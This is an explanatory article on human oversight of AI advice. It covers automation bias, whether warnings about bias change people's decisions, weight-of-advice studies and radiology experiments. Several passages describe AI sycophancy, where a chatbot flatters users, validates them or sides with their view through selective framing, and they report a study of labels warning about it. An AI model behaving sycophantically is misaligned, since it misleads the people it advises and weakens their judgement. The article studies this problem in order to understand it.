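# Human oversight of AI advice in high-stakes decisions, and the limits of warning users about bias

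## Human oversight of AI advice and what a warning is meant to do

Human oversight of AI advice is an arrangement in which a person can check, reject or override an AI's output before it takes effect. In a typical case, a radiologist reading a chest scan sees an AI system's suggestion, "no sign of malignancy", next to the image. Small print below it warns that the AI can make mistakes. The radiologist is free to disagree, and the report goes out under her name. The patient therefore has two protections against a bad suggestion: the radiologist's judgement, and a warning meant to make her more careful.

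Judges who consult a risk score before setting bail can override it, and employers who use software to screen applicants can do the same. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the common name "human-in-the-loop" for a decision-maker with this power. A person who overrode the AI only when it was wrong would do better than the AI alone, a result they call complementarity. They add that people often fall short of it because they cannot tell the wrong recommendations from the right ones. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, observed a similar problem in computer security, where people often fail in the roles that designers give them. She advised designers to keep people out of the loop where they can, and otherwise to build the system so that it supports them. A notice on the screen is one of the easiest forms of support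 to add.

### Notices, and the errors they address

A disclosure gives the user a fact about the source of the advice, for example that it is an AI or who paid for it. A warning is a disclosure that the advice may be wrong or biased. Many warnings give no further detail, but a directional warning includes the direction of the bias, for instance that a system misses small tumours more often than it reports tumours that do not exist.

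The human error that worries people most in these settings is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) divides it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice although she has information that contradicts it. For example, the AI marks an old scar as a tumour, and she orders a biopsy even though last year's scan shows the same scar. In an error of omission, she fails to act because nothing prompted her to, as when she does not report a nodule that the AI left unmarked. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds of error in an experiment with prescribing software.

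According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians with automation bias accept the system's guidance and stop looking for further evidence, and the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. The reassuring suggestion in the opening example may therefore be the dangerous kind. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely, and says that hospitals can reduce it but cannot reliably remove it. A notice on the screen doesn't reduce the radiologist's workload, simplify her task or give her more time.

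An AI's errors may be random, but they can also follow a pattern, and two patterns matter for warnings. A slanted AI gives output that leans in one fixed direction, whoever the user is. For example, a hiring tool might mark down every applicant with a gap in employment. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when this is not warranted, so its direction changes with the user. Two colleagues on opposite sides of a dispute could describe it to the same chatbot and both come away feeling vindicated.

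If the developer knows which way an AI slants, a one-sentence notice can give every user the direction. For sycophancy, a general notice can only state a rule ("it may lean towards your view"), and the user then has to work out what view she conveyed and how much of the AI's agreement is due to it.

Experts also disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, nearly all of whom regarded sycophancy as a significant problem in current systems. The experts broadly accepted that siding with a user's position counts, even when the AI does it quietly through selective framing. Among behaviours directed at the user personally, they reliably recognised flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic but were divided over softened feedback and avoided criticism. If specialists differ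 on this, a user who reads that a chatbot is "sycophantic" may well watch for compliments and fail to notice that it has left out evidence.

### From the notice to the decision

In a survey of research on workplace safety warnings, Conzola and Wogalter (2001) organised the findings around a model of communication in which a message must catch and hold the receiver's attention, then pass through comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, and motivation before it affects behaviour. Their subject was physical danger, where the right response is often obvious once a worker understands the sign. A user who reads "this AI may be wrong" learns very little about what to do with a particular suggestion, whereas "wet floor" is enough for a worker to know to walk slowly or go round. A warning about advice therefore needs a couple of steps that a warning about a floor can mostly skip.

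For the radiologist, the sequence runs roughly as follows.

1. She notices the warning. A line that sits under every scan, in the same place and the same grey type, is easy to stop seeing.
2. She believes it. She may take it for legal boilerplate, or think it applies to weaker systems than this one.
3. She applies it to the case at hand. It is perfectly consistent to accept that the AI errs on some scans and to feel sure that this scan is not among them.
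4. She knows which way to adjust, and how far. "May be wrong" gives no direction. Even with a direction, she needs some idea of the size of the bias, or she will correct too little or too much.
5. She changes the decision. She might have real doubts and still sign, because a second look takes time and the suggestion is probably right.

Small losses at each step of such a chain add up to a large one. If, for illustration, four in five of the users who reach each step get past it, only about a third are left after five steps.

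Psychologists have long studied the fourth step. Wilson and Brekke reviewed attempts to protect people's judgements by forewarning them about biasing information, and Econlib (2010) quotes their summary of the results, which look contradictory. In some studies awareness removed the bias altogether, while in others people adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. So warnings don't always fail, but people who know about a bias and want to correct for it may still not do so accurately.

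### Perception and influence

A researcher can measure a warning's success at any point along this chain, and the result depends on the point chosen. Perception is how trustworthy, objective and competent the user finds the AI. Influence is how far the AI changes her beliefs, intentions or decisions. Perception comes in the middle of the chain and influence at the end, so a warning can appear successful in a study that measures only perception, even if it changed nobody's decision.

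*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 participants discussed real conflicts from their own lives with an AI system. A label that said only "This chatbot is AI" had no detectable effect. A label warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered participants' trust in it and their ratings of its objectivity. But it did not reliably reduce the AI's effect on how right participants felt they had been, or on how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warning may still have had a small effect on these outcomes, and personal conflicts are very different from decisions such as how to read a chest scan. Still, the experiment shows that a warning can change how people see an AI without reliably changing its influence on them, so it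 matters which of the two a study measures.

People may trust an adviser less and still follow it, partly because trust is only one reason to follow advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behavior, not a feeling or an attitude, and point out that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. A warning can lower a radiologist's opinion of the software without shortening her queue of scans, so she may keep following its advice. She might also continue to rate the system highly but check its output more often, in which case a trust questionnaire would not show that the warning had worked.

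Influence is easiest to measure when people give an answer before they see the advice. With numerical judgements, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 10%, the AI suggests 30%, and she settles on 15%, the weight of advice is a quarter. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions nobody records an independent human judgement before the AI gives its advice, and that people who have committed to a first answer may be reluctant to change it.

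### Why lower trust is not the goal

Influence is the better measure of what a warning does, but less influence is not automatically good, because the AI is often right. The usual target is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two ways to miss this target, over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A warning that reduces over-reliance can increase under-reliance.

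An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. An AI gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80 and wrong in 20. Whenever the user rejects the advice, her own decision is right 60% of the time. (She can reject right advice and still decide well if the case has more than one acceptable answer, such as two treatments that would both work.) Without a warning, she accepts 95% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. A warning makes her more careful, and the rates drop to 85% and 50%.

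| Illustrative figures for 100 cases | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice (correct) | 76 | 68 |
| Rejects right advice, still decides correctly | 2.4 of 4 | 7.2 of 12 |
| Accepts wrong advice (incorrect) | 14 | 10 |
| Rejects wrong advice and decides correctly | 3.6 of 6 | 6.0 of 10 |
| Total correct decisions | 82.0 | 81.2 |

As the warning's designers wanted, the user now rejects ten of the AI's twenty errors instead of six. She has also become more selective, since the gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong advice has widened from 25 percentage points to 35. Her accuracy still falls, because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice and she now rejects more of both. Rejecting eight more right suggestions loses her an average of 0.4 of a correct decision each, or 3.2 in total, while rejecting four more wrong ones gains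 her an average of 0.6 each, or 2.4 in total.

The result depends on the assumptions. With the same change in acceptance rates, the warning has no net effect if the user is right in two-thirds of the cases where she rejects the advice, and it helps if she is right more often, so it is more likely to benefit an expert than a novice. The harm comes from the right advice that the user rejects because of the warning. If the warning had cut her acceptance of wrong advice to 50% without changing her acceptance of right advice, she would have made 84.4 correct decisions.

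In yes-or-no decisions, rejecting right advice is always a mistake and rejecting wrong advice is always a correction, so the same acceptance rates give 82 correct decisions without the warning and 78 with it. The second figure is below the 80 that the AI would have scored alone. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a general limit for such decisions. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, a person who accepts less than 2*a* − 100% of its recommendations will always do worse than the AI alone. This leaves less room to override more accurate systems, since the limit is 60% acceptance for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time.

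How often people accept advice only partly determines how accurate their decisions are. In another example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right in seven of ten yes-or-no cases, and a person accepts seven of its ten recommendations. If she accepts the seven correct ones, she scores 100%. If she instead overrides three correct ones, she scores 40%, even though she accepts advice equally often.

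*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures this distinction by comparing three scores. *R* is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses between the two answers. *B* is the participants' actual score. *R*ᵐ falls between them and is the best score possible for someone who, when the two answers differ, follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The gap between *R* and *R*ᵐ is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, and the gap between *R*ᵐ and *B* is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. A general warning bears most directly on the first loss. It doesn't identify which scans the AI has misread, so it can reduce the second loss only indirectly, by getting the radiologist to look harder.

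Guo and colleagues also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it mixes up two problems, knowing how often the AI is right and choosing well given what one can see in the particular case. Under that definition, a radiologist who follows a very accurate system on a scan that gives her no cause for doubt has over-relied if the suggestion later proves wrong, which seems harsh. They would judge her against a rational decision-maker with the same information, who would sometimes be wrong as well. The objection is good, but applying the usual definition requires only the correct answer to each case, and much of the experimental evidence is reported that way.

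The research also has gaps. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. If a study measured only over-reliance, the warning in the 100-case example would look like a clear improvement. In addition, 20 of the 22 papers recruited laypeople or crowd workers.

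## What correcting for a biased adviser requires

A user who learns that an AI may be biased has to use that knowledge to change their decision. When the advice is a number, one can calculate how much the decision should change. Psychologists have measured for decades how far people move towards advice, mostly advice from other people, so one can compare the ideal correction with what people tend to do.

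### The judge-adviser experiment

Researchers usually measure the weight of advice in a judge-adviser experiment, in which a participant (the judge) gives a numerical estimate before and after seeing an adviser's. As a formula,

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and 0.5 means she averaged it with her own initial estimate.

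Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events. He then repeated the questions, showing each student her own first answer and another person's estimate from an earlier study. His sample question asks when the Suez Canal opened, and gives 1905 as the first answer and 1830 as the advice. A student who then settled on 1880 would have moved 25 of the 75 years toward the advice, so her weight of advice would be (1880 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.33. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given the right year.

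### How far people move

The students in Yaniv's experiment gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as the students. Yaniv used the correct dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44. Students who knew more history gave the advice less weight (0.20, against 0.33 for those who knew less), which makes some sense. Even this modest use of advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45. Raising every weight by 0.17, the gap between the two averages, would have improved accuracy by only another 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

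Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term egocentric discounting for judges' tendency to give an adviser's opinion less weight than their own. They also found that judges form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Yaniv attributes the discounting to the fact that judges have access to their own reasons but only to the adviser's conclusion, which makes their own estimates look better supported. Much AI advice also reaches users as a conclusion, such as a score or a label, with little reasoning attached.

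Average weights hide how much individual answers vary. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the answers had a weight of 0.3 or less, 22% had a weight of 0.7 or more, and a fifth fell in between. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) model the process in two stages: the judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then chooses a weight only if she compromises. Correcting for a bias usually requires a partial adjustment, but someone who tends to either adopt or decline advice may respond to a warning by declining it more often instead of adjusting each piece of advice by the right amount.

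People who know a subject have some protection against an adviser who is far off, because they give less weight to advice that is very different from their own view. Yaniv gave 48 students advice that was near their first answer, further away, or very far from it. Among the more knowledgeable students, the weight given to the advice fell from 0.33 to 0.27 to 0.17 as the distance grew. The less knowledgeable students showed no such decline. A moderate bias produces advice that looks reasonable, so even knowledgeable people give it nearly as much weight as advice near their first answer.

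*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest summary of this research, pooling 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, participants moved 39% of the way towards the advice, though signs of publication bias suggest the true figure may be lower. What they heard about the adviser made the most difference. They moved 48% of the way when the description suggested a high-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral, and 32% when it suggested a low-quality one. Bailey and colleagues treat the last two figures as no different, although the gap just reached statistical significance in one of their models. A description that suggests poor advice is fairly close to a warning, and it reduced movement towards the advice by about five percentage points compared with a neutral description.

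Discounting advice may not be a mistake. The usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5 on the advice, because averaging two equally good, independent estimates cancels part of their random error. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but argues that they bring habits from everyday life, where trusting too much can do serious harm. An adviser in the laboratory has no reason to mislead anyone, but participants may not fully believe that. The argument is plausible, and it implies that people already correct somewhat for possible bias before they see any warning.

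### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

Two well-known sets of experiments on computer-generated advice seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoid a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played an admissions officer predicting how well business students would do. Some watched the model make 15 practice forecasts, some made the forecasts themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students.

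Human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's in the student task, and 90 to 97% more in a task that involved ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Across the studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. They too chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had watched only the model. People who had seen their own, larger errors did not lose significant confidence in themselves.

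Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants weighted the advice at 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and at 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. The preference also appeared in forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected aversion to the algorithm.

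The designs differ enough to explain much of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the model's errors, then asked them to choose between the model and a human forecaster, who in most studies was the participant. Logg and colleagues showed no errors and compared an algorithm with other people as sources of advice. They point out that participants in the earlier experiments' control groups, who had not seen the model fail, chose it more often than the human. In their own work, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. People who make forecasts for a living also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) likewise notes in its review that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the relevant field.

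Users therefore have no single, fixed attitude to machine advice that a warning could adjust. A novice who has never seen the system fail may trust it too much, while a specialist who remembers one embarrassing error may trust it too little, and both see the same warning. In the aversion experiments, people watched an algorithm make mistakes, and a warning that an AI makes mistakes is a similar but much weaker treatment. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

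### The ideal correction

None of these experiments shows how much a user should discount a biased adviser, but a simple model gives an answer. The calculation below is not from a published study, and its figures are illustrative.

Suppose that a doctor estimates a patient's risk on a scale from 0 to 100 and an AI does the same. Each piece of advice is the sum of three parts:

advice = truth + bias + noise.

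The bias is the same every time, while the noise varies from case to case and averages zero. Yaniv describes forecasts in the same terms and notes that averaging several reduces the noise, but the average is close to the truth only if the bias is small. The doctor's estimates have no bias, and her errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The AI's noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and is independent of her errors.

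If the AI has no bias and the doctor gives it a weight of *w*, her mean squared error is (1 − *w*)² × 100 + *w*² × 25. This is smallest when *w* = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. It is then 20, compared with 100 if she uses only her own judgment and 25 if she copies the AI.

Now suppose that the AI's estimates are 8 points too high on average and that the doctor knows this. She subtracts 8 from the advice and proceeds as before. If she first thought 50 and the AI's estimate is 70, she treats the advice as 62 and settles on 50 + 0.8 × 12 = 59.6. The weight stays at 0.8 because the corrected advice is as accurate as advice from an unbiased AI. Her mean squared error is still 20, so a bias of known size and direction does not make her final estimates less accurate.

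A notice that the AI "may be biased" puts her in a worse position. Suppose she takes it to mean a bias as likely to be upward as downward, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8. She then has nothing to subtract and can only treat the possible bias as extra noise. This raises the variance of the AI's error from 25 to 25 + 64 = 89, so she lowers the weight she gives the AI's estimate to 100 / 189, or 0.53.

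If the bias is in fact +8, the warning reduces the average upward error in her answers from 6.4 points, at a weight of 0.8, to 4.2 points, at a weight of 0.53. A perfectly rational response to the warning therefore removes only about a third of the error that the bias causes. She could remove the rest only by ignoring the AI, which would return her mean squared error to 100. If the AI is in fact unbiased, the same response raises her mean squared error from 20 to 29, because she discounts good advice. The response lowers her mean squared error only if the bias is larger than about 5 points in either direction.

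A notice may also give the direction of the bias without its size. If the doctor learns only that the AI leans high, and keeps only the upper half of the range of biases she had thought possible, her best response is to subtract about 6 points and use a weight of 0.67.

| What the doctor is told | Her best response | Average error if the bias is +8 | Mean squared error if the bias is +8 | Mean squared error if there is no bias |
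|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weight 0.8 | 6.4 | 61 | 20 |
| "May be biased" | Weight 0.53 | 4.2 | 47 | 29 |
| "Leans high" | Subtract about 6, weight 0.67 | 1.1 | 23 | 41 |
| "8 points too high" | Subtract 8, weight 0.8 | 0 | 20 | 61 |

Most of the benefit comes from telling the doctor the direction of the bias. Changing the warning from "may be biased" to "leans high" cuts the mean squared error from 47 to 23, and adding the exact size only lowers it to 20. But the last column shows the harm done by a directional warning that is false or out of date. If the developer has fixed the bias but left the notice up, a doctor who follows the notice does as badly as one who is unaware of a real bias.

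In this calculation, the value of a vague warning also depends on how much weight the user gave the AI before she read it. A user who copies the AI outright gives it a weight of 1 and, over the range of biases described above, has an expected mean squared error of 89. A warning that lowers her weight to 0.53 reduces that error to 47. Participants in the meta-analysis gave an adviser of unstated quality a weight of 0.37. A user who gives the AI that weight is already below the ideal, and a warning that lowers her weight to 0.32 raises her expected error from 52 to 55. A vague warning can therefore help people with automation bias and harm people who discount advice too much, and a hospital or a court may well employ both.

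Weight of advice is a poor measure of whether someone has corrected for a bias in a known direction. Suppose the doctor who knows that the AI runs 8 points high first estimates 50, and the AI gives 54. She treats the advice as 46 and settles on 46.8, which is further from the AI's figure than her first estimate was, so her weight of advice is −0.8. Logg and colleagues, following earlier research, replaced weights below 0 with 0, a rule that would score her perfect correction the same as ignoring the advice. When the true value is known, the error in the final estimate is a safer measure.

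The model makes the user's task easier than it is in practice. It assumes that she knows how accurate she is, how noisy the AI is and how large its bias might plausibly be, but few people know any of these. It also assumes that the AI's errors are independent of her own, which is false if the AI leans towards what she already believes.

### What the mind has to do

Wilson and Brekke's *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994) sets out the conditions for successfully correcting a bias. A person must be aware that something has biased her judgement, be motivated to correct it, know the direction and size of the bias, and have enough control over her response to make the adjustment. An on-screen notice can make her aware of the bias and may give her some motivation to correct it, but a vague notice omits the direction and size, and no notice can give her control over her response.

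People who lack information about a bias may still try to correct for it. According to Wegener and Petty's flexible correction model, they correct for the bias they believe is there, using their own theory of how it works. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1995), Wegener and Petty found that people who tried to remove an influence from their ratings adjusted them in the direction opposite to the influence they expected. If a person's theory of the bias is right, the correction helps. If it exaggerates the bias, they overcorrect, and if there was no bias, the correction creates one in the opposite direction.

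A persuasion experiment by Petty, Wegener and White (1998) shows this happening. When participants gave the message little thought, a likeable source persuaded them more than an unlikeable one, and an instruction to correct for the source removed the difference. When they thought hard about the message, the source made no difference without the instruction, but with it the unlikeable source became more persuasive. The instruction therefore biased careful readers who had not needed correcting, much as the vague warning in the calculation harms a doctor who already discounts the AI, even though it helps one who copies it.

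Users might get their theory of how an AI is biased from anywhere. A recruiter who has read that hiring software discriminates against women may raise her ratings of all female applicants, even though the tool she is using has a different fault, such as penalising gaps in employment. If the tool's notice includes only the words "may be biased", she has to rely on the news to guess what the bias is.

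Warnings can work better when they point to particular cases. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warning and endorsement cues helped decision-makers adjust AI forecasts for outliers, cases unlike the rest. People may have a fair idea of what the model has missed in an outlier. A cue that singles out such a case shows them where to use that knowledge without changing how much they rely on ordinary forecasts. The same literature review reports that decision-makers with private information tend to weigh AI advice naively, so having knowledge the AI lacks isn't enough by itself.

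Control over one's response is the hardest condition to meet. Research on anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate even when it carries no information, shows why. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Wilson, Houston, Etling and Brekke warned participants that a number they had seen could affect their answers, and it affected them anyway. Epley and Gilovich (2005) found that warnings and payment for accuracy led people to adjust further from a starting point they had thought of themselves, such as 1776 for the year of George Washington's election. Neither had that effect when the experimenter supplied the number, as an AI adviser would.

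Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) qualified that conclusion by finding that people who wanted to be accurate did move further from a supplied number if they were sure which way to move. When people are unsure, extra effort can take them in either direction, and the movements cancel out in the average. This independently supports the lesson of the calculation, that a warning does far more if it gives the direction of the bias. It also suggests that the warnings in some anchoring experiments failed partly because they didn't specify which way to adjust.

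Anchoring also makes the ideal correction harder to apply, because the correction starts from an estimate that the user made alone. A radiologist who sees the AI's marking together with the scan has no such estimate. Suppose that, in the numerical example, the advice has already moved the doctor's estimate 40% of the way towards it. Lowering the weight on the advice from 0.8 to 0.53 then reduces the average error from 7.0 points to 5.7, a fall of less than a fifth instead of a third, because the bias also reaches her answer through what she takes to be her own estimate.

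A user is unlikely to notice when an AI's advice has swayed her. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports that people rate themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American or their own classmates. One explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by introspection, which cannot detect most biases. When a user asks herself whether the AI has swayed her, she finds only her reasons for agreeing with it. Intelligence does not appear to help, since West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability did not have a smaller blind spot. A radiologist can therefore believe a warning that AI advice sways the people who use it, but think it applies to her colleagues and not to her.

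## How professionals respond when AI advice is wrong

Research on automation bias began with aviation, where people have obvious reasons to catch a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which some of the automation failed or gave false indications. The pilots missed events the automation had not reported and acted on reports that other instruments contradicted. Afterwards, they also tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared. Professionals may therefore sincerely believe they checked a machine's advice when they did not.

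In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. People monitored the flight better without it, and those who had it sometimes followed its wrong instructions even though fully reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

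The same researchers tested several remedies in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). They trained some professional crews to recognise automation bias and gave some crews on-screen prompts to verify automated information. Of the remedies in these studies, the prompts are the most similar to a warning on a radiologist's screen. Neither the training nor the prompts had a detectable effect, and crews of two did no better than pilots flying alone. In an earlier experiment with students, similar training had reduced errors of commission but not omission.

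Holding people accountable had mixed results. In the 1998 experiment, telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, perhaps because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), students made fewer errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction may add less for them than for students, who start with little at stake. The same could be true of doctors. Still, in *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch suggested that feeling accountable for one's decisions can help reduce automation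 bias.

### Experience and the reading of breast scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

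A later study found a much larger benefit from experience. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, which ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked. The cases were written reports without images, and each included an AI estimate of cancer risk. In about half of the residents' evaluations, the estimate was deliberately wrong. The residents then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

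| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

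The advanced residents, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging, were almost unaffected by wrong estimates, while the accuracy of radiologists with far more experience fell by 37 percentage points in the earlier experiment. The form of the cases may partly explain the difference. A written report describes the lesion, so a reader who knows what the description implies can see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit. A radiologist has to interpret a mammogram first, and the suggestion can affect what she thinks she sees. The wrong estimates were also far off, by a median of 41 percentage points, and the residents had not first received a series of correct estimates that might have won their trust. Each group had only ten residents, so the advanced group's results are a weak basis for predicting what specialists will do in practice.

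On a five-point scale, the advanced residents' median confidence in the AI's estimates was 5 when the estimates were right and 1 when they were wrong. For early-stage residents, it was 4 and 3. The early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but their accuracy in cases of cancer still fell from 92% to 48%. Their doubts were of limited use without the knowledge to resolve them. A general warning can make users doubt the AI, but the advanced residents' advantage seems to have come from knowing which estimates to doubt.

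Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, which makes the harm look larger than it is. Suppose a radiologist is right in 60% of cases on her own, 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. The gap between the two kinds of advice is 60 points, but wrong advice lowers her accuracy by only 40. The other 20 points are the benefit of right advice. Measuring the harm requires also testing people who do the same task without advice.

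### Wrong advice against no advice

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) included such a baseline. Its 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in 13 American states. Each saw up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the descriptions came with AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a model with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted regions of the chest X-ray.

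| What the clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about two points of the loss, but this difference was not statistically significant. On these figures, clinicians would do worse with the AI than without it if its predictions were biased in more than about one case in five. With explanations, that threshold would rise to about one in three, though the true benefit of the explanations could be zero.

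The explanations probably did little because each one covered only a single prediction. A highlighted X-ray shows which parts of the image contributed to the prediction. It doesn't show that the model makes the same mistake with every patient over 80, which someone could discover only by comparing many cases. A directional warning could have told the clinicians this in a sentence. Sánchez adds that explanations produced after a prediction only approximate how the model reached it, and that a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping the clinician judge whether the prediction is correct.

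Explanations may add little even when the AI is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image regions behind each prediction raised it further, to 88.5%, but that gain was not statistically significant.

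The medical experiments so far mainly concern errors of commission. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham studied errors of omission in breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported in July 2026 that ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

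Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations in those cases (0.44 a second, compared with 0.47), and the fixations were slightly shorter. These changes are small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, which suggests that some readers looked at the cancers but dismissed them. However, the averages cannot show where on the image readers paid less attention.

The same readers did better when the AI marked something harmless. They correctly cleared 39% of those normal cases with the AI, compared with 21% without it. Chen's team inferred that people may find it easier to dismiss the AI's false alarms than to notice cancers it missed, and advised developers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers. But the AI may have made readers less willing to recall patients in general, which would lead them to miss more unmarked cancers and also clear more healthy patients. In one normal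 case, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two with the AI, perhaps because the low suspicion scores on its three marks (35%, 35% and 10%) reassured them.

A doctor who agrees with wrong AI advice might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, accounted for this in a study of 260 spoken consultations between thirteen family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but it showed the doctor possible diagnoses as the conversation went on in only some of them. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not.

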